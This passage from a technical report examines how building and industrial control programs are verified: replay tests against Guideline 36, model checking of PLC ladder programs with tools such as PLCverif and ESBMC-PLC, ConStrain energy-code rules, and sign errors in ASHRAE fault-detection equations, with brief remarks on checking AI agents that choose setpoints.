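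As at NIST, the program needed changes before anyone could test it. Many of the required points were not visible on the network or could not accept new values, and a few were missing. The manufacturer of a library may have to solve these problems only once, but they would recur in every building where a contractor writes a custom program.

Statewide Electric ETP's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation*, a summary of the same project, mentions a second pilot on an open-source version of the guideline. A script can also be wrong, as the 15 pascals in the NIST test suggest, so its writers need to check it before using it to fail a product. *Guideline 36 Conformance Test v2.0* (Blum, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) offers free software for confirming that a script exercises the intended logic and that its expected results are accurate. ASHRAE set up a committee in 2026, SPC 236, to turn the draft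 test into a standard.

### What a passed test leaves open

A recording from a working building usually begins when equipment is already running. Suppose an air handler's fan starts at 8:55 and the recording begins at 9:00. The controller holds the duct pressure setpoint for ten minutes after the fan starts, so it begins trimming the setpoint at 9:05. The specification starts its timer when the recording begins, so it holds the setpoint until 9:10. The two setpoints then differ even though the controller's program is correct, and they can still differ after both timers have expired.

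A record also covers only the modes that occurred, so data from three days in June provide no evidence about frost protection. Active tests can reach other modes, but only those for which somebody has written a script. A record can also miss a brief command that falls between two samples, because many building automation systems cannot record a large number of signals every few seconds.

Wetter and colleagues call replay "formal verification", a term computer scientists normally use for a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated property for every possible input. Replay is formal in the sense that the specification is executable and the pass criterion is a formula, but it shows agreement only for the recorded inputs. A controller with ten on/off inputs can receive 2^10 combinations at each step, so there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible histories over ten steps, and a test run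 covers one of them. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of industrial controllers for all such histories, but they need different tools.

A replay test doesn't detect broken equipment. If a damper is stuck, the controller can still send the right command and pass. It can also pass if the program reads the wrong sensor, because the wrong readings are recorded as inputs and the specification uses them too. The Berkeley group leaves sensors, wiring and machinery to other commissioning tests. Fault detection rules can also catch some of these problems.

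Replay also does not test whether the specification is any good. Wetter and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking whether the program follows the specification, from validation, which is checking whether the sequence and the building together meet the owner's needs. They assign validation to the design stage, when the designer can simulate the sequence with the building.

One group tried writing performance tests for finished buildings. One test required the room temperature to stay within 0.5 °C of its setpoint for at least 45 minutes of every hour. Another allowed a damper signal to oscillate no more than four times an hour. The software for these tests worked, but designers and commissioning providers told the group that no accepted thresholds existed. An owner could still write such numbers into a contract, but might face an argument over whether they were reasonable.

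### Controllers that are free to choose

Replay suits a controller with fixed logic because its specification determines a single correct output. An AI agent that sets the supply air temperature may have several acceptable choices. On a mild, dry afternoon, 13 °C and 15 °C might both keep the rooms comfortable at a similar cost. If the specification computes 13 °C and the agent chooses 15 °C, a replay test records a 2 °C error even though both temperatures are acceptable.

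Widening the tolerance doesn't solve this, because the test would then accept 15 °C on a humid day too. The agent could also switch between 13 °C and 15 °C every two minutes without leaving the range, and wear out the valve.

The agent's earlier decisions also affect its later inputs. For example, it might cool the building before dawn, when electricity is cheap, and then let the rooms warm up slowly during the day. At two in the afternoon, the specification receives room temperatures that would never have occurred if it had been controlling the building. It can still compute an output, but comparing that output with the agent's no longer shows whether the agent's plan for the day was better or worse. A fixed controller doesn't have this problem as long as its outputs match the specification's, because the specification would have produced much the same temperatures.

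Supplying an executable copy of the agent, as the working report requires for a vendor's machine learning block, would only partly help. If the agent's output varies between runs, even an identical copy can fail the test. If it doesn't vary, a match shows that the installed agent is the one the vendor supplied, but not that its decisions are acceptable.

An engineer can specify conditions that every acceptable action must meet, rather than a complete control sequence. For example, the heating and cooling valves must never be open together, and the supply air setpoint may change by no more than 1 °C in ten minutes. Software can check a record of the agent's actions against these conditions without computing what the agent should have chosen. But the engineer has to think of every condition that matters, including those a complete control sequence would meet without anyone stating them.

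Replay is still useful when the agent only writes setpoints and a conventional program moves the valves and dampers. The record includes the setpoints as inputs, and checking it against the specification shows whether the program responded to them correctly, but not whether the agent chose them well.

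## Proving properties of a controller program for every input

Model checking automatically searches for any input history that makes a program violate a stated property. If it rules out every such history, engineers have a proof that the property holds for all inputs, which a replay test can't give them.

### The scan cycle

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs one control program repeatedly, in scans that usually take 1 to 100 milliseconds. As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior explain in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), the controller copies all its sensor readings into memory at the start of each scan and computes its outputs from the stored values. A change in a sensor reading during a scan therefore has no effect until the next scan.

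Many PLC programs are ladder diagrams, which look like the wiring diagrams of the relay panels that PLCs replaced. Each rung sets an output according to a combination of conditions. An ordinary output follows its conditions on every scan, but a latched output stays on until another rung resets it. Latches, timers and counters carry information from one scan to the next, so outputs can depend on events hours earlier.

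This rigid cycle makes proofs easier. A ladder program normally contains no loops within a scan, so a fixed set of equations describes everything one scan can do.

### From a requirement to a logical property

Take the requirement "the heater never runs while the fan is off". For a PLC, it becomes a statement about the end of each scan, when the outputs go to the equipment: whatever the inputs have been, either Heater is false or Fan is true. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, this is

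AG (Heater → Fan)

AG means "in every state the program can reach", and the arrow means "implies".

Some requirements involve a delay, such as an alarm that must sound within five scans of a fan failure. Others require that something be possible. For example, a program that never turns the heater on satisfies the formula above, so an engineer should also check that some input history turns it on.

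### A heater that stays on

Suppose an air handler with an electric heater has three inputs. Run is true when the building wants air, Trip is true when the fan motor has overloaded, and Cold is true when the room needs heat. The program has three rungs:

1. Fan is on if Run is true and Trip is false. Otherwise it is off.
2. If Cold is true and Fan is on, latch Heater on.
3. If Cold is false, reset Heater.

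The heater can start only while the fan is running, so the program looks safe. A model checker would examine it as follows.

First, it translates the rungs into equations. With F for the fan, H for the heater, and R, T and C for the three inputs, one scan computes

F = R and not T

H = C and (previous H or F)

Next, it leaves the inputs free to take any value in every scan. It writes out the equations for one scan, then two, then three, and each time a solver looks for values that end with H true and F false. One scan gives no solution, because the heater starts off and needs the fan to come on. Two scans give this one:

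| Scan | Run | Trip | Cold | Fan | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | on | on |
| 2 | true | true | true | off | on |

The fan motor trips while the room is still cold, and nothing resets the heater. With no air moving, the room will probably stay cold and the heater will stay on. A tester who let the room warm up before stopping the fan would have missed this.

The repair is to make rung 3 reset Heater if Cold is false *or* Fan is off. The second equation then reduces to H = C and F. (The latch no longer does anything, and an ordinary output would have been enough all along.)

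### From a few scans to all of them

If the solver finds no violation in 20 scans, there could still be one in the 21st. Induction can prove the property for every scan. The solver first checks that the property holds after the first scan. It then searches for a state that satisfies the property but can violate it after one more scan. For the repaired heater, no such state exists, because the program computes H as C AND F, which is false whenever F is false. The property therefore holds after every scan. A stronger version, k-induction, assumes that the property has held for k scans in a row before checking the next.

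Induction can fail even when the program is correct. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, give the example of two counters that count the same pulses and must reach their limit together. Suppose the limit is 5 and the counts are 3 and 4. Both outputs are off, so the property holds, but the next pulse turns on only one of them. The real program can never have unequal counts, but the property alone doesn't rule them out. Assuming a longer run of good scans doesn't help, since the counters could have stayed at 3 and 4 throughout if no pulse arrived. Someone has to add the fact that the counts are always equal, which the solver can then prove as well.

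Another method avoids this problem by computing every state the program can reach. It starts with the initial state, adds every state that one scan can lead to, and repeats until it finds no new states. But the number of states can become enormous when a program has many timers and counters.

### PLCverif at CERN

Few control engineers write temporal logic. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a tool called PLCverif so that they don't have to. The tool aims to hide the formal methods from PLC developers (Darvas, Fernández Adiego and Blanco Viñuela, *PLCverif*, 2015).

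The engineer can choose a requirement pattern and fill in the blanks, for example "if *Heater* is true at the end of a scan, then *Fan* is true". Each pattern has a matching temporal logic formula. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernández Adiego, 2022) describes how the tool translates the program into a mathematical model and removes parts that can't affect the requirement, such as the lighting logic when the requirement concerns a heater. The tool then runs an existing model checker and reports any counterexample. A later extension accepts requirements in restricted English through a program called FRET. *From Natural Language Requirements to the Verification of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2023) reports the extension's use on two critical CERN systems.

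In *Formal verification of UNICOS-CPC PLC Baseline Objects*, Dao used PLCverif to check the standard building blocks of a CERN control framework and found that the OnOff block violated safety requirements. A fault in a standard block matters more than one in a single program because every program that uses the block inherits it. The work also produced clearer specifications of how the block should behave.

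*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how CERN also used the tool for another laboratory, to check the personnel access system of FAIR, a particle accelerator at the GSI research center in Germany. This system keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam, and its program has too many configurations to test them all. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team developed the program, and another verified it. The verification exposed discrepancies, and the program was amended until it matched the formal requirements.

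Keeping the teams separate makes the program and the property less likely to share a misreading, as they did in Kim and colleagues' gripper task.

### The ESBMC-PLC tools

ESBMC is an open-source model checker for C and other languages. In 2026, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior published a series of extensions that let it read PLC programs. The extensions accept ladder diagrams in two file formats, as well as Structured Text, a Pascal-like language, once the open-source compiler MATIEC has translated it into C. They don't directly support function block diagrams, the PLC notation closest to CDL, so they are not ready for checking control sequences for buildings.

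The October paper, *ESBMC-PLC*, reports the largest evaluation. It covers 241 ladder programs, each with a property and an expected verdict.

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proof for every scan | 127 |
| Violation | 90 |
| Proof that fails to account for an arithmetic overflow | 7 |
| Refusal, because the program uses an unsupported feature | 17 |

Half of the runs took at most about 0.03 seconds, and no verdict was wrong once the team corrected one expected answer. That answer was for a textbook circuit meant to stop a motor from running forward and in reverse at once. The circuit is safe because its second rung uses the value the first rung has just computed. An earlier translation used the value from the previous scan instead, which produced a violation that the real program doesn't have.

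These results are good, but the programs were easy. The team wrote 217 of the 241 programs itself. The tool accepted only 115, or 28 percent, of the 413 programs by other people that the team collected from GitHub. Of the 104 that the team could check further, at least half had six or fewer contacts, outputs and blocks. The GitHub programs came without properties, so the team could use them to test the tool's translation but not its verdicts.

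All 127 proofs also concern properties that a single scan preserves from any starting state. ESBMC's induction can't prove other properties without extra facts. It could not prove any correct version of the two-counter program, but it found the bug in every faulty version. PLCverif proved all the correct versions in 16 seconds or less, using a model checker that computes the reachable states.

This undercuts the claim in *ESBMC-PLC+*, published in June, that the new tool is a "strictly stronger alternative" to PLCverif for common programs. Dantas and colleagues had found it 400 to 2,000 times faster than nuXmv, one of the model checkers that PLCverif can use, on programs with two timers. With eight timers, nuXmv didn't finish within two minutes. But they ran nuXmv on their own translation, without PLCverif's simplification steps. In October, the team ran PLCverif itself, with the related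 checker NuSMV, on 207 of the benchmark programs. PLCverif agreed with ESBMC-PLC on every program and never took more than two seconds. The two tests used different programs, so their timings aren't strictly comparable, but the October test is fairer.

### When the verifier misreads the program

A model checker proves properties of a translation of the controller program, so if the translation is wrong, the proof may not apply to the original program.

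The first ESBMC-PLC release was an extreme case of this. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) explains that the release opened graphical ladder files without an error message but translated them into an empty program, so all the outputs stayed off. A property such as "the pump runs only when the pool is low" was therefore true, and the tool reported the program as safe.

To catch subtler errors, the team wrote a second account of what ladder diagrams mean. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, describe it as an executable semantics, a set of rules precise enough for a computer to run a diagram scan by scan. They ran 13 programs this way and compared the results with ESBMC's verdicts. The two agreed on ten. All three disagreements came from ESBMC's treatment of timers:

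- **A stairwell light.** A motion sensor turns the light on, and a timer keeps it on afterwards. The stated property allowed the light only while the sensor was active or a manual switch was on. ESBMC had skipped the timer, so it missed the violation and certified the program.
- **A traffic light, in two versions.** ESBMC let the timers' outputs take any value. It then reported that all four phases could be active at once, which real timers would never allow.

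By October, the team had listed 17 defects in its translation, six of which could have produced a false proof. It had fixed those six or made the tool reject the affected programs. It had also added a check that compares one scan of each translated program with the C code from MATIEC. The check found no differences in the 104 GitHub programs. However, K-ESBMC also uses MATIEC as the reference for its timers, so both checks could miss a mistake in MATIEC.

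Secret code causes a similar difficulty. The access system at FAIR uses functions from Siemens, the controller's manufacturer, whose code is locked. CERN had to add its own versions of several of these functions to PLCverif, including one for emergency stops. The proof holds for the real controller only if these versions behave like the originals.

### When the hardware differs from the model

A correctly translated program can still behave differently on a particular device. In *ESBMC-Arduino*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) show this with a tank alarm on a small, cheap controller board. The level sensor gives a reading from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100, divides by 1,023 to get a percentage, and sounds an alarm at 80 percent.

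At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88 percent full. The multiplication gives 89,800, but the board stores integers in 16 bits and can't hold a number above 32,767. The value wraps around to 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264, so the program calculates 23 percent and the alarm doesn't sound. The same program is correct on a 32-bit board, so a proof that assumed 32-bit integers would not have revealed the error.

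The team wrote this example to show the problem and found no real case of it in 123 programs by other people. When the team told the verifier only to use 16-bit numbers, it gave 54 warnings, all false because they depended on sensor readings the hardware can't produce, such as −32,764. Limiting each input to its real range removed all 54 warnings, but the verifier still couldn't prove those programs safe. It proved 32 of the 123 safe and left the other 91 undecided. Nobody ran the programs on physical boards.

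Proofs also depend on assumptions about timing. In one of the October tests, the tool proved that a timer would respond within 50 milliseconds if every scan took 10 milliseconds. A single 40-millisecond scan increased the actual response time to 80 milliseconds.

### When the property is wrong or missing

A stairwell light is supposed to stay on for a while after someone walks past. The K-ESBMC paper nevertheless treats the light's violation of its stated property as a serious hazard that ESBMC had missed. The October paper presents the same property as an engineer's mistaken first attempt and replaces it with a limit on how long the light can stay on after the last movement.

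The program did have a real fault, which the property didn't cover. Pressing the manual button switches the light's toggle on, but the next rung switches it off again in the same scan, so the button never works. ESBMC-PLC warns that the two rungs can conflict, but proving either property about the motion timer would not have revealed the broken button.

Dantas and colleagues measured how much such properties miss. They made 60 small changes to two benchmark programs, such as swapping one kind of timer for another. Forty of the changes altered a program's behavior, but the properties supplied with the programs caught only 11, or 27 percent. They then tried 15 small programs with properties they had designed to observe the relevant feature, and these properties caught 32 of 73 behavior-altering changes, or 44 percent. Some of the altered behavior may have been harmless, but the results show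 that a program can change a great deal while all its proofs still hold.

### Proved safe and badly run

The traffic light that ESBMC wrongly rejected satisfies its safety property, because the two directions never get a green light together. However, it gets stuck in the north–south phase, so cars going east and west wait forever, which the safety property does not rule out.

The property only forbids something bad. The requirement that the lights eventually change is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. PLCverif can express such requirements in temporal logic, but the ESBMC-PLC tools handle only the simpler case of a response within a fixed number of scans or milliseconds.

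Even full temporal logic is not enough to prove that a heating system will bring a room to 20 °C within an hour. The model checker lets the inputs take any value, so it will find a history in which the heater runs all day and the thermometer still reads 12 °C. To rule this out, the engineer would have to add a model of the room, its walls and the weather, and the proof would then depend on that model too. The same applies to energy use. The repaired heater program could run the heater while the cooling valve is open, and the proof about the fan would still be valid.

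Leaving the inputs unconstrained is useful when the requirement is an interlock, because the proof then holds in any building and any weather. It also means these proofs can establish little about comfort or cost, which depend on the building and the weather.

### A neural network that chooses setpoints

A neural network is also a program, but the same tools can't check it directly, for two reasons.

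One difficulty in verifying a neural network controller is its arithmetic. Ladder programs consist mostly of true-or-false conditions, with a few timers and some integer calculations. A network computes its output through long chains of multiplications and additions, usually on fractional numbers, and ESBMC-PLC's arithmetic blocks accept only integers. ESBMC-Arduino doesn't model even the much simpler calculations of an ordinary control loop. It replaces the loop with a block that may output any value in its permitted range. This is safe because it includes everything the real loop could do, but Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a property depending on the loop's actual output can't then be proved. Fernández Adiego's 2025 talk, *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, listed control systems with neural networks as part of the roadmap for CERN's verification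 work.

The other reason is that the right setpoint is hard to specify, and a much better solver wouldn't change that. A permitted range is easy to write down, but a value within it can still be wrong for the conditions. If an engineer could write down the right setpoint for every case, there would be little need for the network.

Engineers can still prove properties of the program between the network and the machinery. They treat the network's setpoint as another free input and check that the heater never runs without the fan, whatever the setpoint is. The proof still holds if the network is retrained or replaced, because it doesn't depend on which setpoint the network chooses. It covers only commands that pass through the program, so it doesn't cover an agent that can switch the heater directly.

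## Rules that judge a plant from its operating data

Many building owners have neither the control program needed to prove a property nor the executable specification needed for a replay test, but most can record temperatures, airflows and valve commands. Software can check these records against rules about how a working plant behaves. Such rules can detect a stuck damper, and they leave an AI agent free to choose among several acceptable actions.

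### ConStrain: an energy code clause as a rule

ConStrain is an open-source program from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that tests operating data against the control requirements of energy codes. It began as a tool for checking computer models of buildings. Modelers often reviewed only a simulation's inputs, which can't reveal a bug in the simulation software, so the developers decided to check the simulated temperatures and airflows over time, according to PNNL's *Control Strainer (ConStrain)*. The same rules can also check a real plant because a building automation system records the same kinds of data.

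Each rule starts as a clause in a code. Chen (2023), in *Control Strainer*, uses a clause on dampers from ASHRAE Standard 90.1, an energy code for commercial buildings. Ventilation dampers must shut automatically while an empty building warms up, cools down or stays at its night temperature. There are two exceptions, for ventilation that reduces energy costs and for ventilation that another code requirement demands. The team's rule works like this:

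1. If the building is occupied, the result is "untested".
2. If the building is empty, the economizer is off, and the outdoor or exhaust airflow is above a small tolerance, the result is "false", meaning a violation.
3. If the building is empty and there is no such violation, the result is "true".

Without the "untested" result, a record that covered only office hours would have to count as a pass or a failure, even though it contains no evidence for either.

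The rule still returns "true" for some nights when the damper never had to close, for example because the economizer ran all night. "Untested" would be a more accurate result. The rule also has no input for the second exception, so a laboratory that has to ventilate at night could fail while complying with the code.

Some clauses are too vague to become rules as written. Standard 90.1 forbids a heat pump's electric backup heater from running when the heat pump alone can meet the heating load. Chen points out that the code doesn't define "can be met", which could mean within five minutes or within an hour. Whoever writes the rule has to pick a time limit, and that choice may determine whether a building passes.

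By 2023 the library covered 18 requirements of Standard 90.1. The team chose them by energy impact from the list that Rosenberg and colleagues had used in their field survey. PNNL's *Documentation for ConStrain* now also lists Guideline 36 sequences among the program's uses. Besides running handwritten checks, ConStrain can learn checks from the data of compliant buildings, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *ConStrain*. A learned check is only as reliable as the evidence that those buildings complied, and when a plant fails one, the failure is harder to trace to a particular clause.

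### From one rule to a hundred cases

A verification case applies one rule to one controller, such as the night setback rule to the thermostat in room 101. The user chooses the rule, connects each of its inputs to a recorded point, and supplies any constants.

The number of cases grows quickly. One of PNNL's buildings has 33 zones with three rules each and five air handlers with five rules each, which makes 99 + 25 = 124 cases before counting three smaller units. ConStrain can run many cases in parallel, but somebody still has to set them up. *Control Performance Verification* (2023), a conference paper on the project, demonstrates a way to automate the setup. The software reads a data set that comes with a semantic model, creates the cases from the model, runs them and reports the results.

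Units are another source of error. Lei, Lerond and colleagues (2026) note in *Control Strainer (ConStrain)* that users must convert their data to the units each rule expects, because the program doesn't. Suppose a rule limits tap water to 43 °C and someone supplies a reading of 105 °F, which is about 41 °C. The program would treat it as 105 °C and wrongly report a violation.

Chen also lists the data that several of the rules need. For example, three economizer rules need the outdoor airflow and its minimum setpoint. An owner could use such a list to decide what the automation system should record, preferably before the period to be checked begins.

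### What the evaluations found

Chen describes two failures in simulated buildings in detail. In one, outdoor air kept flowing into an empty building, and the controls that run the fans intermittently at night were not working correctly. In the slides, Chen appears to attribute this to an error in the simulation software, which a review of the inputs would miss. In the other, a modeler had set a water heater to 60 °C, while the code limits water from public restroom taps to 43 °C.

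The water heater result shows the risk of checking a convenient substitute for what the code regulates. The clause concerns water at the tap, but the failure was based on the heater's setpoint. Many real buildings store water at about 60 °C to control *Legionella* bacteria and mix it with cold water before it reaches the tap. Such a building could comply with the code and still fail this rule.

Chen describes one test on a real building, Building 59 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The code requires an air handler that serves several zones to adjust its supply air temperature automatically, over a range of at least a quarter of the difference between the design temperatures of the supply air and the room. The data set didn't include the design room temperature, so the team assumed 73 °F, based on the thermostat settings. The supply air temperature varied between 63 and 70 °F, and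 the building passed.

The assumption almost certainly didn't change the result. A 7 °F range is a quarter of 28 °F, so even with a design supply temperature of 55 °F, the building would fail only if its design room temperature were above 83 °F.

The test may not have confirmed that the adjustment is automatic. Chen concludes that the air handler adjusts its temperature according to the outdoor temperature or the building's load, but the data listed for this rule are only the supply air setpoint and the design room temperature. The air handler would also have passed if an operator had typed in 63 °F in summer and 70 °F in winter. To test whether the adjustment is automatic, the rule would also need the outdoor temperature or some measure of load.

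One requirement in one building is little evidence about how well ConStrain works in the field. The project has more experience with simulations. Lei and colleagues report that the developers of an energy analysis tool for Washington State run ConStrain whenever they change their code, to check that the change hasn't disturbed the simulated controls.

### Guideline 36: the state selects the equations

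ConStrain's energy code rules test whether a plant meets a legal requirement, while Guideline 36's fault rules test whether its temperatures and pressures make sense given the controller's commands to the equipment. The guideline has 15 equations, called fault conditions, for an air handler that serves many zones.

Most of them apply only in certain operating states. If the supply air is 8 °C warmer than the mixed air, for example, this is normal during heating but points to a fault during free cooling. ASHRAE (2024) defines the states in an addendum approved that February. For a unit with a single outdoor air damper and no return fan, the definitions are:

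| State | Heating valve | Cooling valve | Outdoor damper | Equations that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heating | Open | Closed | Minimum | 8 |
| 2. Free cooling | Closed | Closed | Between minimum and fully open | 9 |
| 3. Free and mechanical cooling | Closed | Open | Fully open | 9 |
| 4. Mechanical cooling | Closed | Open | Minimum | 8 |
| 5. Unknown or dehumidification | Any other combination | | | 4 |

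The software determines the unit's operating mode from the commanded positions, not the actual ones. If the controller tells the heating valve to close and the valve sticks open, the software still classifies the unit as being in free cooling. It then applies the equations for free cooling and reports the unexpected warmth as a fault.

An air handler that heats and cools the same air all day is in state 5, but none of the four equations for that state tests for this. They detect low duct pressure, mixed air that is too cold or too warm, and too many changes of state. ASHRAE notes that state 5 may result from a programming error but can also be normal, for example when a unit cools air to remove moisture and then reheats it. The 15 equations don't use humidity, so they can't distinguish dehumidification from a programming error.

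A unit with both valves closed and its damper at the minimum is also in state 5, because free cooling requires the damper to be open further. A leaking valve would be easy to notice then, but the equations for leaking valves don't apply in state 5.

The state definitions suit a conventional control sequence, which moves through the first four states in order. An AI agent that sets valves and dampers directly might open the cooling valve with the outdoor damper at 60 percent. This could be sensible, but it puts the unit in state 5, which turns off most of the checks. If the agent writes only setpoints, the usual states still apply.

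### Five of the equations

In the equations below, S, M, R and O are the temperatures of the supply, mixed, return and outdoor air. F is how much the fan warms the air, 1 °C by default. Each sensor has an allowed error, e. The default is 1 °C for supply and return air, and 3 °C for mixed air, because warm and cold streams often mix unevenly. For outdoor air, the default is 1 °C if the sensor is at the unit and 3 °C if the whole building shares it.

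**Condition 2: the mixed air is too cold.**

M + e_M < min(R − e_R, O − e_O)

Mixed air can't be colder than both the return air and the outdoor air that form it. Suppose the return air reads 21 °C and a sensor at the unit reads 5 °C outdoors. The rule allows for an error of 1 °C in each of these readings and 3 °C in the mixed air reading, so it reports a fault only when the mixed air reads below 1 °C. An error in any of the three sensors could cause this fault. The rule applies in every state, as does condition 3, which checks for mixed air that is too warm.

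**Condition 4** is met when the unit changes state more than seven times in 60 minutes. Changes this frequent suggest a badly tuned loop or a mechanical problem.

**Condition 6: the unit takes in the wrong amount of outdoor air.** In states 1 and 4, the damper should be at its minimum. The software can estimate the share of outdoor air from the temperatures:

outdoor share = (M − R) / (O − R)

If the return and outdoor temperatures stay the same and the mixed air is at 11 °C, the outdoor-air share is −10 / −16, or about 63 percent. If the share should be 20 percent, the difference is 43 percentage points, which exceeds the default limit of 30. A stuck damper is one possible cause.

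The rule applies only if the return and outdoor temperatures differ by at least 6 °C. If they differed by 2 °C, an error of 1 °C in the mixed air reading would change the calculated share by 50 percentage points. But the default minimum of 6 °C is too small for the 3 °C error allowed in the mixed air reading, which can also change the share by 50 percentage points and make a healthy damper fail the check. With the other defaults unchanged, the minimum would have to be at least 10 °C to prevent this.

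**Condition 7: full heating isn't enough.**

S < setpoint − e_S, while the heating valve command is at least 99 percent

The controller is commanding full heat, but the supply air is still too cold. The heating valve may be stuck closed, or the hot water may be too cool. Other possible causes are a leaking cooling valve, a dirty or undersized coil, and a stuck damper.

**Condition 8: the air changes temperature during free cooling.**

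|S − F − M| > √(e_S² + e_M²)

Both coils should be off in this state, so the supply air should be as warm as the mixed air plus the heat from the fan. With the default errors, the right side is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 °C. Adding the errors directly would give 4 °C. The square root gives a lower limit because two independent sensors are unlikely to have their largest errors at once and in opposite directions. The guideline adds the errors directly in other conditions, such as Condition 2.

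### From a true equation to an alarm

An equation can be true for a few minutes in a healthy plant. When a heating valve closes, the coil is still full of hot water and keeps warming the air for a while. The guideline therefore filters the results:

1. The software samples each temperature once a minute and uses the average of the last five minutes.
2. It determines the operating state and evaluates only the equations that apply.
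3. It suspends the evaluation while the unit is off, and for 30 minutes after a change of mode, such as from morning warm-up to normal occupied operation.
4. An equation must stay true for 30 minutes without a break.
5. The software then sends the operator an alarm with a description of the fault and the list of possible causes.

These delays can hide a fault in a unit that changes state often. Suppose an air handler alternates between 20 minutes of free cooling and 20 minutes of heating. It changes state three times an hour, well below the limit in condition 4. But a rule that applies only in free cooling can never stay true for 30 minutes, so on a plain reading of the text, it will never raise an alarm.

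The guideline has a test mode for commissioning that sets both delays to zero for two hours, so an engineer can check an alarm without waiting. In August 2026, ASHRAE opened a public review of an addendum that adds an "Alarm Test Mode" to speed up functional testing.

### A leaking valve in a fan coil unit

A fan coil unit is similar to an air handler but smaller, and it has no outdoor air supply. It heats or cools room air using a fan and one or two coils. In July 2021, ASHRAE (2021) approved an addendum with control sequences for these units and five fault conditions, which are numbered separately from those for air handlers.

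Condition 5 is for a unit that can only heat. When the room needs no heat, the controller closes the heating valve, and the supply air should be about as warm as the return air. If it is much warmer, hot water is probably leaking through the valve. The rule should therefore detect a fault when

S − R ≥ √(e_R² + e_S²) + F

The default error is 1 °C for each sensor, and the default fan heat for these smaller units is 0.5 °C, so the threshold is √2 + 0.5, or about 1.9 °C.

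The table shows three invented units in rooms at 22 °C, all with their heating valves commanded closed.

| Unit | Return air | Supply air | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 22.0 °C | 22.5 °C | 0.5 °C | No fault |
| Small leak | 22.0 °C | 23.5 °C | 1.5 °C | No fault |
| Large leak | 22.0 °C | 26.0 °C | 4.0 °C | Fault |

In the healthy unit, the fan accounts for the whole difference. In the second unit, leaking water adds 1 °C, which could also be a sensor error, so the rule misses the leak. The third unit exceeds the threshold, and the operator gets an alarm after 30 minutes. The possible causes listed in the alarm include an error in either sensor, a heating valve that leaks or is stuck open, and gas or electric heat that is stuck on.

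This rule can find the leak only if the fan runs while the room needs no heat. If the designer has the fan stop at those times, the software suspends the evaluation because the unit is off.

### The same rule with the wrong sign

ASHRAE's 2021 addendum describes condition 5 as a temperature rise across an inactive heating coil, but its equation has ≤ where that description needs ≥:

S − R ≤ √(e_R² + e_S²) + F

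With this version, the three units give the opposite results.

| Unit | Difference | Rule with ≥ | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 °C | No fault | Fault |
| Small leak | 1.5 °C | No fault | Fault |
| Large leak | 4.0 °C | Fault | No fault |

An alarm programmed from the published equation would have gone off for healthy units but not for the worst leak. The 2021 rule flags the small leak, but it also flags every healthy unit, so an operator can't use the alarm to detect that leak.

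Condition 4, for units that can only cool, was also wrong. It should find a drop in temperature across a cooling coil that is supposed to be off. The published equation was

S − R ≥ √(e_R² + e_S²) + F

This rule detects a rise in air temperature. If chilled water leaks through the valve and cools the air from 22 to 19 °C, S − R is −3 °C, which is below the threshold of 1.9 °C. A bigger leak lowers S − R further, so the rule could never detect the fault it is described as detecting.

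The 2021 text also numbered the operating states inconsistently. Its table defined state 2 as cooling and state 3 as neither heating nor cooling, but its list of fault conditions swapped the two numbers. Condition 3 requires the cooling valve to be at least 99 percent open. A programmer who followed the table would have checked for this only in the state where the valve is closed, so the condition could never have been true.

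The same mix-up could have hidden the wrong sign in condition 5. That rule applies in state 2, which the table defined as cooling. A unit that can only heat never enters that state, so the rule would never have run or raised false alarms.

### Errors in the air handler rules

The rules for air handlers had errors too. ASHRAE (2021) corrected some of them in an addendum approved that March. The addendum added the missing state definitions for units with return fans, so programmers no longer had to invent their own. But its equations for single-zone air handlers still contained mistakes, which ASHRAE corrected in the February 2024 addendum.

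One was in condition 3, which should detect mixed air that is warmer than both the return and the outdoor air. The old equation compared it with the *cooler* of the two:

M − e_M > min(R + e_R, O + e_O)

On a winter day with return air at 21 °C and outdoor air at 5 °C, mixed air at 16 °C is normal. But the left side of the old rule is 13 and the right side is min(22, 6) = 6, so the rule reports a fault. The corrected rule uses max instead of min, so it compares 13 with 22 and reports no fault. The old rule would have raised false alarms through much of the winter.

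The mistake in condition 9 is harder to notice. This rule should report a fault when the outdoor air is too warm for free cooling but the unit is relying on free cooling anyway. The old and new versions differ in one sign:

- Old: O + e_O > setpoint − F + e_S
- New: O − e_O > setpoint − F + e_S

Suppose the setpoint is 13 °C and the fan adds 0.5 °C, so free cooling works up to 12.5 °C outdoors. If the building uses one shared outdoor sensor with an allowed error of 3 °C, the old rule reports a fault above 10.5 °C, even though free cooling still works at that temperature. The new rule reports one only above 16.5 °C. The allowance for sensor error is meant to prevent false alarms, but it made the old rule stricter.

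The addendum also changed the sign of the fan heat in condition 14, which looks for a temperature drop across a cooling coil that should be off. A fan between the two sensors warms the air and offsets part of the drop, so the threshold has to be lower. For an air handler that serves many zones, the default values now give a threshold of about 2.2 °C instead of 4.2 °C. If a leak cools the air by 4 °C and the fan warms it by 1 °C, the measured drop of 3 °C is now large enough to detect. The addendum's opening summary of changes omits this correction.

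At least one similar error seems to remain in the 2024 addendum. Some buildings have separate ducts for warm and cool air, with an air handler for each. For the warm duct's air handler, condition 3 should detect a temperature rise across a heating coil that is off, but the equation still subtracts the supply temperature from the return temperature. This tests for a drop, so a leaking heating valve can't trigger the condition.

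The lists of possible causes also contain a mistake. For single-zone units whose supply air is too warm during full cooling, the 2024 text lists chilled water that is too cold as a possible cause. The list for multi-zone units correctly gives the water temperature as "too high".

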